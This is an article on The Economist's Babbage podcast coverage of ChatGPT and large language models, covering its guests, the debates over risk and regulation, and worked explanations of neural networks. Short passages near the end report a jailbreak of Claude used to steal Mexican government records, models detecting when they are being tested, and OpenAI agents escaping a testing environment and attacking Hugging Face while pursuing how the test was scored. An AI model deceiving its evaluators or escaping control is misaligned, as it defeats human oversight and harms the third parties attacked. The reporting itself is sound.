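# Alok Jha's Babbage podcast on ChatGPT and large language models, 2022–2024

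## First explanations of ChatGPT and GPT-4, December 2022 to April 2023

*Babbage* is a podcast about science and technology that The Economist releases every week. The name refers to Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century. The host is Alok Jha, the newspaper's science and technology editor. Jha's biography on the SXSW London website lists earlier work as a science correspondent for ITN and The Guardian, documentary series for the BBC and three popular science books. Kenneth Cukier, who hosted the programme before Jha, stayed at The Economist as deputy executive editor and still presented occasional episodes.

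Between 2022 and September 2024 the programme made a series of episodes about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other media in response to a request. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the Californian company OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the subject to a mass audience. By early February 2023 the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100m monthly active users, according to The Economist's *How AI chatbots could change online search*.

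### Next-word prediction and its errors

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the unfinished sentence "The Nobel prize for physics in 1921 went to", the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on patterns in its training material. "Albert" gets a high probability because many sentences about that prize continue that way. The software adds the word and repeats the calculation to get "Einstein". It produces longer answers in the same way, one piece at a time.

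A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or made up. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence’s new frontier*, a leading article of June 2022, gave an example: asked who won the Nobel prize in physics in 1625, a model may offer Galileo, Bacon or Kepler, although the first prize dates from 1901. The sentence calls for a physicist's name, and the date makes a 17th-century one likely. Prediction alone includes no step that checks the premise, and a name is a more typical ending than a remark that the prize did not yet exist.

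The Economist's writers had not settled on what this implied about understanding. In its 2023 article on search, The Economist said that models hallucinate because they "do not actually understand what they are saying". Eight months earlier, its leading article had credited foundation models with "a grasp of language" and called them "a new form of creative, non-human intelligence". The mechanical explanation of the 1625 error works whether or not models understand what they say.

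### What the public record contains

Most of the programme's audio is now available only to subscribers. The Economist announced its paid service in September 2023, in a press release that also mentions a 2022 award to Babbage from the Association of British Science Writers (reproduced in Podnews, *The Economist announces the launch of Economist Podcasts+, an audio subscription service*). According to Tobitt's *Why The Economist has put its podcasts behind a paywall* (2023), the weekly shows went behind the paywall around the start of November, with some early episodes left free as samples. The Economist offered transcripts on request in March 2024, and notes to later episodes direct readers to economist.com/podcasts for them.

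The episodes from 2022 and early 2023 have no free transcripts. Their public text is the episode notes, which briefly name the subject, host and guests and usually reduce a guest's argument to a clause. The notes use an editorial "we" and do not quote Jha, so any opinion in them is the programme's. Articles that The Economist published around the same time contain much of the missing reasoning, but they do not record what anyone said on air.

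### An episode older than ChatGPT

Babbage's first explanation of ChatGPT was largely a repeat. The Economist's *The tech behind ChatGPT* went out on 27 December 2022 as a favourite from the year's archive. The original, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence enters its industrial age* (2022), went out on 7 June, almost six months before ChatGPT existed. The original ran for 38 minutes and the repeat for nearly 45. According to the December notes, Ludwig Siegele, an Economist technology journalist, explains why ChatGPT was "taking the world by storm". That must be new material, and it probably accounts for most of the extra length.

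The rest of the episode was about foundation models, large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Siegele's main claim was that they could have as large an economic impact as electricity. The notes don't give an argument for this, but they link to one in *They can have abilities their creators did not foresee*, a briefing The Economist published the same week in June. Economic historians use the term "general-purpose technology" for inventions such as the steam engine and the electric motor, which drive productivity over decades. Such a technology improves quickly, applies across many sectors and leads to further inventions in the businesses that adopt it.

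The briefing had strong evidence that the models were improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5bn parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175bn. GPT-3 could also do things GPT-2 had given no sign of, such as writing usable computer code. It was also plausible that the models would have a broad range of uses, since companies were already adapting foundation models to sift customer feedback, document calls about health care and create interactive stories. Programmers with access to Copilot, a coding assistant built on GPT-3, were using it for a third of their code in the most important programming languages. The case that the models would have as large an effect as electricity was weaker. It rested on their resemblance to earlier technologies and on the enthusiasm of researchers and investors, and The Economist reported no measured gains in productivity.

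Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about the new "ecosystem" around these models. In the briefing, he said that building models used to be "speculative and artisanal" but had become predictable, so AI was "moving into its industrial age", a phrase that gave the June episode its title. This predictability meant a company could spend a large sum on a bigger model with some confidence that it would be better. A few firms could then build models and rent them to many others. OpenAI charged between $0.0008 and $0.06 for about 750 words of output.

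The same arrangement concentrates power, as Clark said in the briefing, warning that "institutions can no longer keep up". Training Google's PaLM model cost more than $10m, according to an estimate in the June leading article, and even Stanford University could not afford the supercomputers needed for work at that scale. The optimistic half of Clark's account calls for care because Anthropic competes in the industry Clark was describing. The warning about universities is easier to believe because the costs support it.

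Harry Yeff, a British beatboxer and composer known as Reeps One, trained a model on hours of vocal percussion and then performed with it. The briefing quotes him calling this a "conversation with the machine". The model produced sounds that were new to Yeff, who then learned to make them. He expected many artists to use AI to extend their skills in this way. His case was favourable because he chose the training material and owned the result. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom The Economist cites in the same briefing, feared the opposite outcome, a "Turing trap" in which so much effort goes into imitating human abilities that machines replace workers, who then lose the power to bargain for a share of the gains.

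Kate Crawford, who wrote "Atlas of AI", was the critic in the episode and considered why the technology was proving so controversial. The notes do not record her reasons. The briefing does not mention her, so its objections cannot be attributed to her, but they show which complaints were current. In a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had argued that some output was semi-random repetition of the training data, and that models tended to make up answers to questions with nonsensical premises. Other researchers had found that GPT-3 completed sentences about Muslims with violence far more often than sentences about other religious groups.

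This early coverage gave less space to loss of control over AI. The June leading article dismissed the idea of malign machines, calling foundation models "light-years from the sentient killer-robots beloved by Hollywood", and treated control by a handful of companies or governments as the more serious worry. The briefing gave the fear slightly more space, including a scenario in which Connor Leahy, a leader of the open-source project Eleuther, imagined an AI that builds a better AI, which builds a better one still.

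### GPT-4 on trial

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, The Economist released *Is GPT-4 the dawn of true artificial intelligence?*, a 43-minute episode hosted by Jha. The episode's notes begin enthusiastically, listing ChatGPT's ability to write essays, fiction and code and to design websites, and adding that "you'd be forgiven for thinking there's little it can't do". GPT-4 could also take photos as input and wrote more smoothly. The notes give ChatGPT "over 100 million monthly active users" without attributing the figure to UBS.

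Two limits follow the praise. GPT-4 hallucinated, and it could not refer to events after September 2021. The second limit exists because a model has no patterns to draw on for events after its training text ends. It also makes hallucination worse, because the model can still answer questions about those events fluently. In 2026 models still have a training cutoff, but chatbots routinely search the web for anything newer. Hallucinations have become less common but still occur.

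Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, joined Jha to explain the model (the notes misspell her name as "Laikata"). Her explanation is available only in the audio. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a model trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and then adjusted using human feedback. It omits the model's size, hardware, computing power and training data, citing competition and safety. An outside academic could therefore explain how models of this type work but could not establish what made GPT-4 better than its predecessor.

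Siegele returned to test GPT-4, and the programme also ran "something like a Turing Test". In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The notes don't include the procedure or the result. Even a clear pass would have been weak evidence of human-level intelligence. A short conversation mostly tests whether a machine can sound human, which is close to what next-word prediction trains it to do.

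The last guest was Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur known for scepticism about current AI. He was asked how important GPT-4 was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The programme summarised his answer as "Not very", and added that such systems would affect everyone's life, for good and ill.

Marcus explained his reasoning in a separate article that month, *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, which the computing magazine Communications of the ACM republished. "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure", he wrote. He was impressed by its scores on standardised tests such as the LSAT, used for admission to American law schools, its ability to process images and its quick adoption in commercial products. He considered it a failure because problems of truthfulness and reliability, which he had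 described a year earlier in the essay "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall", remained unsolved. In his view, nobody could yet rely on such a model to guide a robot or a programme of scientific research.

Marcus used search as an example. GPT-4 alone would need frequent and massive retraining to keep up with the news. Microsoft had connected it to current results in its Bing search engine, but Marcus wrote that hallucination there "remains rampant". Current information had not stopped the false answers, which suggests that the two limits in the episode notes needed separate remedies.

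Marcus disagrees most sharply with the June 2022 coverage about scale. The Economist had reported then that larger models kept acquiring abilities that nobody had designed into them, and that nobody knew the limit. Marcus judged GPT-4 clearly better than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only "quantitatively better", with much the same weaknesses. The article does not specify what would count as a qualitative improvement, which makes the claim hard to test. A reader could cite the exam results as evidence of one, and Marcus could reply that GPT-4 still made the same kinds of errors.

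Marcus's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Without knowing the training data, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4 had solved an exam question or had been trained on a very similar one. They also could not predict which tasks it would fail at, and so could not forecast its effects on society. But the same ignorance weakens the verdict on AGI, because outsiders who could not explain GPT-4's success could not be confident that the method behind it would not lead to AGI. The verdict concerned GPT-4 in March 2023, and later systems have made parts of it out of date. In January 2024, the notes to *Babbage* still listed the episode, "with Gary Marcus", as essential listening.

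### Worry under a different host

On 26 April 2023 the programme moved from the technology's capabilities to how much harm it might cause. Cukier, not Jha, hosted The Economist's *How worrying is generative AI?*, so its framing should be attributed to the programme rather than to Jha. According to the notes, the "speed, the visibility and the hype" surrounding generative AI could seem alarming, although automation had changed work before. The specific danger they describe is to the jobs of content creators and white-collar workers.

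All four guests were Economist journalists. Abby Bertics and Arjun Ramani explained how LLMs work, the risk they posed and what to do about it. Callum Williams, who writes on economics, discussed workplace disruption, and Tom Standage, the deputy editor, asked how governments could regulate AI without hindering innovation. The GPT-4 episode had included an academic and a prominent sceptic, but this one relied on the newspaper's own judgement on a subject where outside experts disagreed strongly. A month earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI.

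Calum Chace, a writer on AI, gave an outside opinion of that judgement in 2023, after interviewing Cukier for the London Futurists Podcast. Chace thought most media coverage of AI was poor and called The Economist an "honourable exception". He wrote that it had delighted in "sneering about AI hype" for some years after the advances of 2012, but that it was now hard to name an outlet that understood or explained the technology better. He credited Cukier with a significant part in the change. Chace was praising the newspaper as a whole, and he was writing about a guest he had interviewed.

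Chace criticised The Economist for seldom looking more than about five years ahead and for avoiding the question of what AGI, or machines able to do nearly all paid work, would mean. Cukier replied that such developments were probably fifty years away and that newspapers did not usually look that far ahead. He also doubted that AGI was possible, and called the idea of a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human "crazy". Chace pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI might arrive within a decade, and that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a central estimate of 2026 for a basic form of it. The criticism applies only partly to Babbage, because its GPT-4 episode included the question of AGI, though the guest who answered it was a sceptic.

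## Interviews on promise, danger and regulation, July 2023 to January 2024

Between July 2023 and January 2024 the programme turned to interviews with well-known figures in computing and philosophy. The notes rarely include Jha's questions, so there is little public record of what he pressed his guests on. The guests set out more of their reasoning in books, articles and other interviews, but those are not records of the broadcasts.

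### Regulating uses, fearing misuse

Vint Cerf appeared on 5 July 2023. Almost 50 years earlier, Cerf and Bob Kahn had designed TCP/IP, the rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. According to the notes to The Economist's *Vint Cerf on how to wisely regulate AI*, Jha asked about the state of the internet and its lessons for generative AI. Cerf thought governments could regulate LLMs without stifling innovation if they based the rules on specific applications.

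The notes don't include Cerf's reasons, but the usual argument for this approach is that the same model can write a birthday poem or recommend a drug dose, and an error matters far more in the second case. A rule about medical advice covers the dangerous use without restricting the poem. The approach works less well when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a weapon, that person can use it without a company offering that application. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, includes both duties that depend on use and duties for developers of general-purpose models.

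Cerf was a vice-president of Google, a fact disclosed in the notes. Regulating AI by how it is used suits a large developer because part of the burden falls on the businesses that adopt its models, although Google would bear some of that burden too because it also sells applications.

Mustafa Suleyman followed on 13 September. He had co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and then Inflection AI. According to The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman on the coming age of AI*, he predicted that everyone would soon have a personal AI assistant to plan and arrange tasks, and that AI would help researchers with problems from climate change to famine. The risks were that bad actors could influence elections with disinformation or turn synthetic substances into weapons. Suleyman had a commercial interest in the prediction about assistants, because Inflection's main product was Pi, a chatbot that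 it marketed as a personal AI.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people could cause a catastrophe by using very powerful AI as a weapon or by losing control of it. The two dangers in the notes to Suleyman's episode are both forms of misuse, but his book "The Coming Wave", published that month, also covers loss of control. It describes four features that make AI and biotechnology hard to contain: small groups can do disproportionate harm with them, they improve quickly, they have many uses, and they can increasingly act without a person approving each step.

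Suleyman's book presents containment as a dilemma, because unchecked technology could lead to catastrophe and the surveillance needed to stop every misuse could lead to a dystopia. He proposed outside audits of AI systems, and using the few suppliers of advanced chips as a choke point to slow development and gain time. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he refused to call himself an optimist or a pessimist, saying "I'm just observing the facts as I see them". The proposals would have constrained his own company, which makes them more credible than the forecast about assistants.

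### AI in the laboratory

A week later, on 20 September, the programme covered AI's potential to speed up research in *How AI promises to revolutionise science*. The Economist's notes to the episode begin with the complaint that discussions of AI tend to focus on its risks. Jha hosted with his colleagues Abby Bertics and Tom Standage, and the guests were working scientists.

The best-established example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function depends on how the chain folds. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. Biologists knew, for instance, that the nucleus of a cell has gates that let material in, but knew little about how the gates were built. AlphaFold's predictions helped them work out the structure,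 according to The Economist's companion article, *How scientists are using artificial intelligence*.

Jane Dyson, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, said that AlphaFold was useful but that scientists should be aware of its limitations. The notes don't list them, though her research suggests one. She studies proteins that have no fixed shape for all or part of their length, and a single predicted structure can mislead researchers about a protein that works by moving between many shapes.

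Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, described AlphaMissense, a tool the company had released that week to connect genes with disease. It estimates whether a one-letter change in DNA that alters a protein is likely to be harmful. DeepMind reported that AlphaMissense had classified 89% of the 71m possible changes as either likely harmful or likely harmless, when human experts had confirmed only 0.1%. A doctor would need evidence beyond these predictions before making a diagnosis.

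In the companion article, Kohli admitted that "we don't really completely understand" how AlphaFold arrived at the structure of the gates. That matters less in a laboratory than in a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers can compare a predicted structure with experimental data and discard it if it is wrong, whereas someone asking ChatGPT a question often has no similar way to check the answer.

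Kunal Patel, a producer on the programme, met Ross King and Erik Bjurström of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, who argued that self-driving laboratory robots could make research more efficient. In such a laboratory, software proposes a hypothesis and chooses an experiment to test it, a robot runs it, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment. King's earlier robot, Adam, used this process in 2009 to study the functions of yeast genes. The efficiency comes partly from running around the clock and partly from skipping experiments that would reveal little.

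Kohli was the guest with a commercial stake, but the case for AlphaFold did not depend on his word. Its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel prize in chemistry in October 2024. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind essay that Kohli co-wrote, reported that one in three postdoctoral researchers used LLMs for literature reviews, coding and editing. That figure measures adoption, and researchers could adopt LLMs widely without making discoveries any faster.

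### What "more nuanced" implies

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence, was the guest on 22 November. Li, whose team created the image database ImageNet, wanted people to treat AI as a tool that enhances human abilities rather than replaces them. She asked for attention to disinformation, bias and job disruption. Her memoir, "The Worlds I See", had just come out. In a McKinsey interview about the book, *Dr. Fei-Fei Li sees 'worlds' of possibilities*, she called for systems of governance that put human dignity and well-being first.

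A few months later, Li stated the underlying idea in another interview, with Issues in Science and Technology, which used her sentence as the title, *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (2024). If AI is a tool, the people who build and use it remain responsible for what it does. The notes describe Li only as an academic, but she had also been chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, and in 2024 she co-founded an AI company, World Labs.

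Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. According to the notes to The Economist's *Fei-Fei Li on how to really think about the future of AI*, fears of it had "dominated the global conversation" since the launch of ChatGPT, and Li took "a more nuanced approach". The comparison implies that people who put extinction first think less carefully, as does "really think" in the title. The notes also use "pressing" only for the other dangers. This wording is the programme's, not Jha's or Li's. But the position the notes describe is a different order of priorities, and a careful person could arrive at the opposite order.

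The word "dominated" had some basis. More than 30,000 people had signed the open letter calling for a pause, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Three weeks before the episode, world leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, had agreed that powerful AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase quoted in Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. But in September The Economist's leading article *How artificial intelligence can revolutionise science* had described the same debate as focused on bias and discrimination, job losses "and even, some say, the extinction of humanity". By that account, two of Li's three subjects were already prominent. The notes to the Cerf, Suleyman and science episodes do not mention existential risk.

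The notes leave out an argument made by people who put existential risk first. Connor Leahy, who had appeared in The Economist's 2022 briefing, gave a version of it on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, knowledge and intelligence, so a highly capable system pursuing a goal has a reason to acquire them. Leahy argued that, by default, it would disempower other intelligent beings that got in its way, though he does not expect AI to hate anyone.

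*The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a reason why developers might fail to prevent this. Training that makes today's systems behave well could stop working once systems can tell when they are being tested, or once they face situations unlike those in their training. The argument requires only a superhuman system whose goals differ somewhat from human ones, and that system need not be malicious or conscious.

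The argument for putting extinction risk first is that extinction would affect everyone and could not be reversed, whereas a company can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it harmed. AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These are personal judgements that aren't based on past cases, but even a 1% chance would be intolerable in an airliner or a power station. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said in a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Suleyman and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement.

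Li's priorities also have a good defence. Bias and disinformation were hurting people in 2023, and regulators could measure whether a remedy worked. Nobody could then point to a system that pursued goals persistently enough to escape human correction. Testing models before release and holding developers responsible for the results would help with both present harms and loss of control, although the notes make the two concerns look like rivals.

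Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, was the guest on 27 December. Little is public about the episode beyond its title, "Daniel Dennett on intelligence, both human and artificial", listed in the archive below The Economist's *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision*. Dennett had argued in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay in The Atlantic in May 2023, that passing off AI as a person should be a crime, like forging money. Makers of scanners and copiers already build in technology that recognises banknotes, and he wanted a comparable system of watermarks for AI, with heavy penalties for companies that evaded it.

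Dennett explained the danger in The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), which took place shortly before his death that April. If people can no longer tell whether they are talking to a human, he said, they will lose the ability to trust one another, which "could be the end of civilisation". His response to the idea of a machine that becomes conscious, takes over the world and enslaves people was "Yawn!" Leahy's argument, which does not require a conscious machine, is stronger than the one Dennett dismissed. Dennett's own fear links deception to the end of civilisation, whereas the notes to Li's episode list disinformation as one of the pressing problems and treat the end of civilisation as a separate debate.

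### Altman and Nadella at Davos

Jha presented the episode of 24 January 2024, but Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, conducted its main interview. She had questioned Altman and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, a week earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos. No guests in the series had a larger commercial stake. According to *The Sam and Satya show* (2024), The Economist's article on the interview, Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of OpenAI and was putting its models into Word and Windows.

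Altman and Nadella both expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, although Nadella accepted that some wages would fall. Altman suggested judging models by the share of human tasks they could do. According to *And will it double IT spend to 10% of the World GDP?*, a blog post about the conversation, he used an illustrative figure of 10% for GPT-4, which was probably too high, and asked whether the next model would reach 12%, 15% or 20%.

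Altman described progress towards AGI as "surprisingly continuous", like successive versions of the iPhone. He said people would panic for two weeks when AGI arrived and then carry on with their lives. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* (2024) contrasts this with a February 2023 blog post in which Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world". The statements are compatible, since a danger can arrive gradually, but the emphasis had changed a great deal in eleven months.

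Minton Beddoes pressed Altman hardest on a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to such a system. Altman replied that the board would need time to reconsider, and that he hoped to go on selling products. He had also said that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant. OpenAI stood to upset its largest investor by declaring that it had built AGI, so it had a financial reason to leave the term vague.

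She also asked whether Altman would halt the technology if he sensed danger. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no 'big red button'* (2024) reports that he said there was no "big magic red button" for blowing up a data centre. He said safety lay in "the many little decisions along the way", such as delaying GPT-4 by seven or eight months. He compared AI to aeroplanes, which bring enormous benefits although they sometimes crash. The comparison works for accidents that investigators can study afterwards, but it does not answer people who fear an accident that leaves no one to investigate it. OpenAI had made the decision to delay GPT-4 itself, but Nadella said nation states would "absolutely" have a say in which systems were ready for release.

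### Catastrophe in 2026

The programme returned to the subject with The Economist's *AI catastrophe could be around the corner* (2026). The episode almost certainly came out on Wednesday 11 March. Its notes are undated, but the artwork's file name contains a timestamp for that day, Babbage comes out on Wednesdays, and the notes link to articles of 5 March. Jha and Alex Hern, The Economist's AI writer, spoke to Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer.

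The institute is a research body inside the British government that tests leading models, sometimes before their release. It had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Unlike Suleyman, Altman and Nadella, Beaumont and Leung did not sell AI, but their institute had its own reasons to stress the dangers because its job was to look for them.

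The dangers in the 2023 notes were mostly predictions. The notes of March 2026 discuss whether a catastrophe is imminent and cover both paths to one. Bad actors were gaining the means to cause destruction, and evidence was "building" that models were becoming more capable of deceit. According to the notes, AI developers were also putting speed before safety. The notes cite a dispute between America's government and Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

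The Economist's briefing *Accelerate like hell* (2026), linked in the notes, provides the evidence. Hackers stole a huge number of Mexican government records after tricking Anthropic's model Claude into treating the work as a legitimate security test. Researchers showed that AI could redesign the genes for toxins so that companies that make DNA to order would not recognise them, although they proposed a fix. As for deceit, Anthropic's latest models could sometimes detect when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low.

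These cases documented the kinds of misuse Suleyman had warned about. They were weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, and the briefing also counts a "Chernobyl moment", a single deadly or ruinous disaster, as a "catastrophe". The programme's interest in existential risk did not rise steadily after 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is among the best-known people to warn of extinction. Jha interviewed him after his 2024 Nobel prize, but the notes to that interview, The Economist's *Geoffrey Hinton*, are about whether machines think and understand.

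Stronger evidence of loss of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Breaking into another company was useful even for that modest goal, much as Leahy's argument would predict. Babbage covered the attack in *OpenAI's alarming escape*, which does not credit Jha. Its guests included Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

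## The four-part series on how generative AI was built, March 2024

In March 2024 *Babbage* moved from public figures' opinions to how the technology works. Jha hosted a four-part series on how the first artificial neurons led to the LLMs behind ChatGPT. The first episode, The Economist's *The science that built the AI revolution—part one* (2024), came out on 6 March and ran for 43 minutes. The other parts probably followed on the next three Wednesdays.

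The notes list 17 contributors from outside The Economist. Seven worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or its museum, and the notes list none of the 17 as working for an AI company. Most were academics explaining their own field, unlike Altman and Nadella, who had a product to sell in January. MIT's news office published quotes from its researchers' interviews.

The Economist also announced a live event on Thursday 4 April, for which subscribers could submit questions about AI. Soka University, in California, lists the series among podcasts on a page about online teaching. The listing is a recommendation to teachers and doesn't show that any class used the episodes.

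### Part one: brains and the first artificial neurons

Part one covered what intelligence is and how human intelligence relates to artificial intelligence. Daniel Glaser, a neuroscientist at London's Institute of Philosophy, appeared with Ainslie Johnstone, an Economist journalist, and with Dawood Dassu and Steve Garratt of UK Biobank, a health study that scans volunteers' brains. The computer scientists were Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal.

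A neuron in the brain receives signals from other neurons through connections of varying strength, and fires when the combined signal is strong enough. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described this mathematically. An artificial neuron weighs its inputs, adds them up and passes on a result. MIT News quotes Rus as calling the early version "essentially a step function", meaning that its output jumped from off to on at a set value.

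To give an example that is not from the programme, a neuron might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with a weight of 0.6 on each and a threshold of 1. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires. If only one input is 1, the sum is 0.6 and the neuron stays off. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make it fire whenever at least one input is 1. The weights and threshold determine how the neuron behaves, so teaching it means finding the right values for them.

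A single neuron of this kind cannot perform some tasks, whatever its weights and threshold. For example, it cannot fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The threshold would have to be above zero, or the neuron would fire with no input at all, and each weight would have to reach the threshold alone. But then the two weights together would exceed the threshold, so the neuron would also fire when both inputs were on. A small network can do this task by feeding an "either" neuron and a "both" neuron into another neuron, which fires only when "either" is on and "both" is off. Layers of neurons can therefore handle tasks that are impossible for a single neuron, provided that a person or a procedure can set all the weights.

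### Part two: how networks learn

The Economist's *The science that built the AI revolution—part two* was about that procedure and the mathematics behind it. Glaser returned, and the new guests included Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Anil Ananthaswamy, who wrote "Why Machines Learn".

To train a network, software compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out how each weight affected the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the rate at which the error changes as a weight changes. With a step function, the gradient is usually zero, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Later networks therefore use functions whose output changes gradually.

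One step of arithmetic illustrates the method, using another example that is not from the programme. A neuron multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5. The input is 2 and the correct answer, or target, is 3.

- The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4.
- The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error.
- The learning rate, which controls the size of the step, is 0.1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.
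- The output is now 2.6, and the squared error has fallen to 0.16.

Another step takes the weight to 1.46, close to the ideal 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to a weight of 2.9 and raised the error to 7.84.

In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the error only through the neurons after it. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying the effects of each step. Suppose the input of 2 came from an earlier neuron that had multiplied an input of 1 by a weight of 2. The error changes at a rate of −4 as the final output rises, and the final output changes at a rate of 0.5 as the earlier neuron's output rises. Multiplying these rates by the earlier neuron's input of 1 gives the gradient for its weight, −4 × 0.5 × 1 = −2. The software reuses the results from each layer to calculate the gradients for the layer before it,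 which makes it practical to adjust billions of weights.

LLMs learn by the same procedure. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes how training software compares the predicted piece of text with the one that actually came next, then sends the error back through the model to update its weights. Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, appeared in part four of the series.

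Robots need a different kind of training, because nobody can supply the correct answer for every leg movement. According to MIT News, Pulkit Agrawal of MIT, who appeared with the graduate student Gabe Margolis, described training in simulation, which he called "a digital twin of reality". A simulation provides an environment but no examples to copy, so the software uses reinforcement learning, or "learning by trial and error". It tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking, but its success carries over to the real world only as far as the simulation resembles it. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to LLMs. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), reasoning models are rewarded for correct answers to reasoning tasks.

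### Part three: pictures and game chips

Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, but AI took off only a quarter of a century later. The notes to The Economist's *The science that built the AI revolution—part three* credit big datasets and specialised computer chips, which researchers adopted while trying to make machines recognise objects. Fei-Fei Li, whose views on AI's risks the programme had covered in November, returned for this part. The other guests included Pietro Perona of the California Institute of Technology, who had supervised Li's doctorate, and Kelly Clancy, who wrote "Playing with Reality", a book about games.

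Li's team collected pictures from the web into ImageNet and used crowdsourcing to label them. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet contained over 14m images in more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators also ran an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that it drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. Entrants trained their programs on the same set of about 1.2m images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every program on the same unseen pictures.

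The main score was the "top-5 error", the share of pictures whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. According to the textbook, the winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won. In their paper, the three reported 15.3% for a version that used extra training images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That lead of almost 11 percentage points persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks.

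AlexNet's creators trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a graphics chip repeats the same simple calculation for a huge number of points, doing many at once. A neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations, multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results, and many of these can be done at once because they don't depend on one another. Gamers had been the keenest buyers of Nvidia's chips for three decades, according to The Economist's 2023 notes to its business podcast *Money Talks*. By then, AI had briefly taken the company's value above $1trn.

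Robert Ajemian, an MIT research scientist who appeared with his colleague Karthik Srinivasan, gave data and computing power nearly all the credit. According to MIT News, he told the programme that today's architectures are "not that different" from those of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. This describes AlexNet well, since its basic design dated from the 1980s, but it fits the years that followed less well. By 2015 the winning error rate had fallen to 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that the textbook gives for a trained human, even though the competition's training images had not changed. Faster chips helped, but new designs made it possible to train much deeper networks.

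### Part four: how AI became generative

*How AI became generative*, the 49-minute final part, covered the step from recognising things to producing them. According to its notes, the boom of 2022 came from "old algorithms that had been taught some new tricks". For text, the most important trick was attention.

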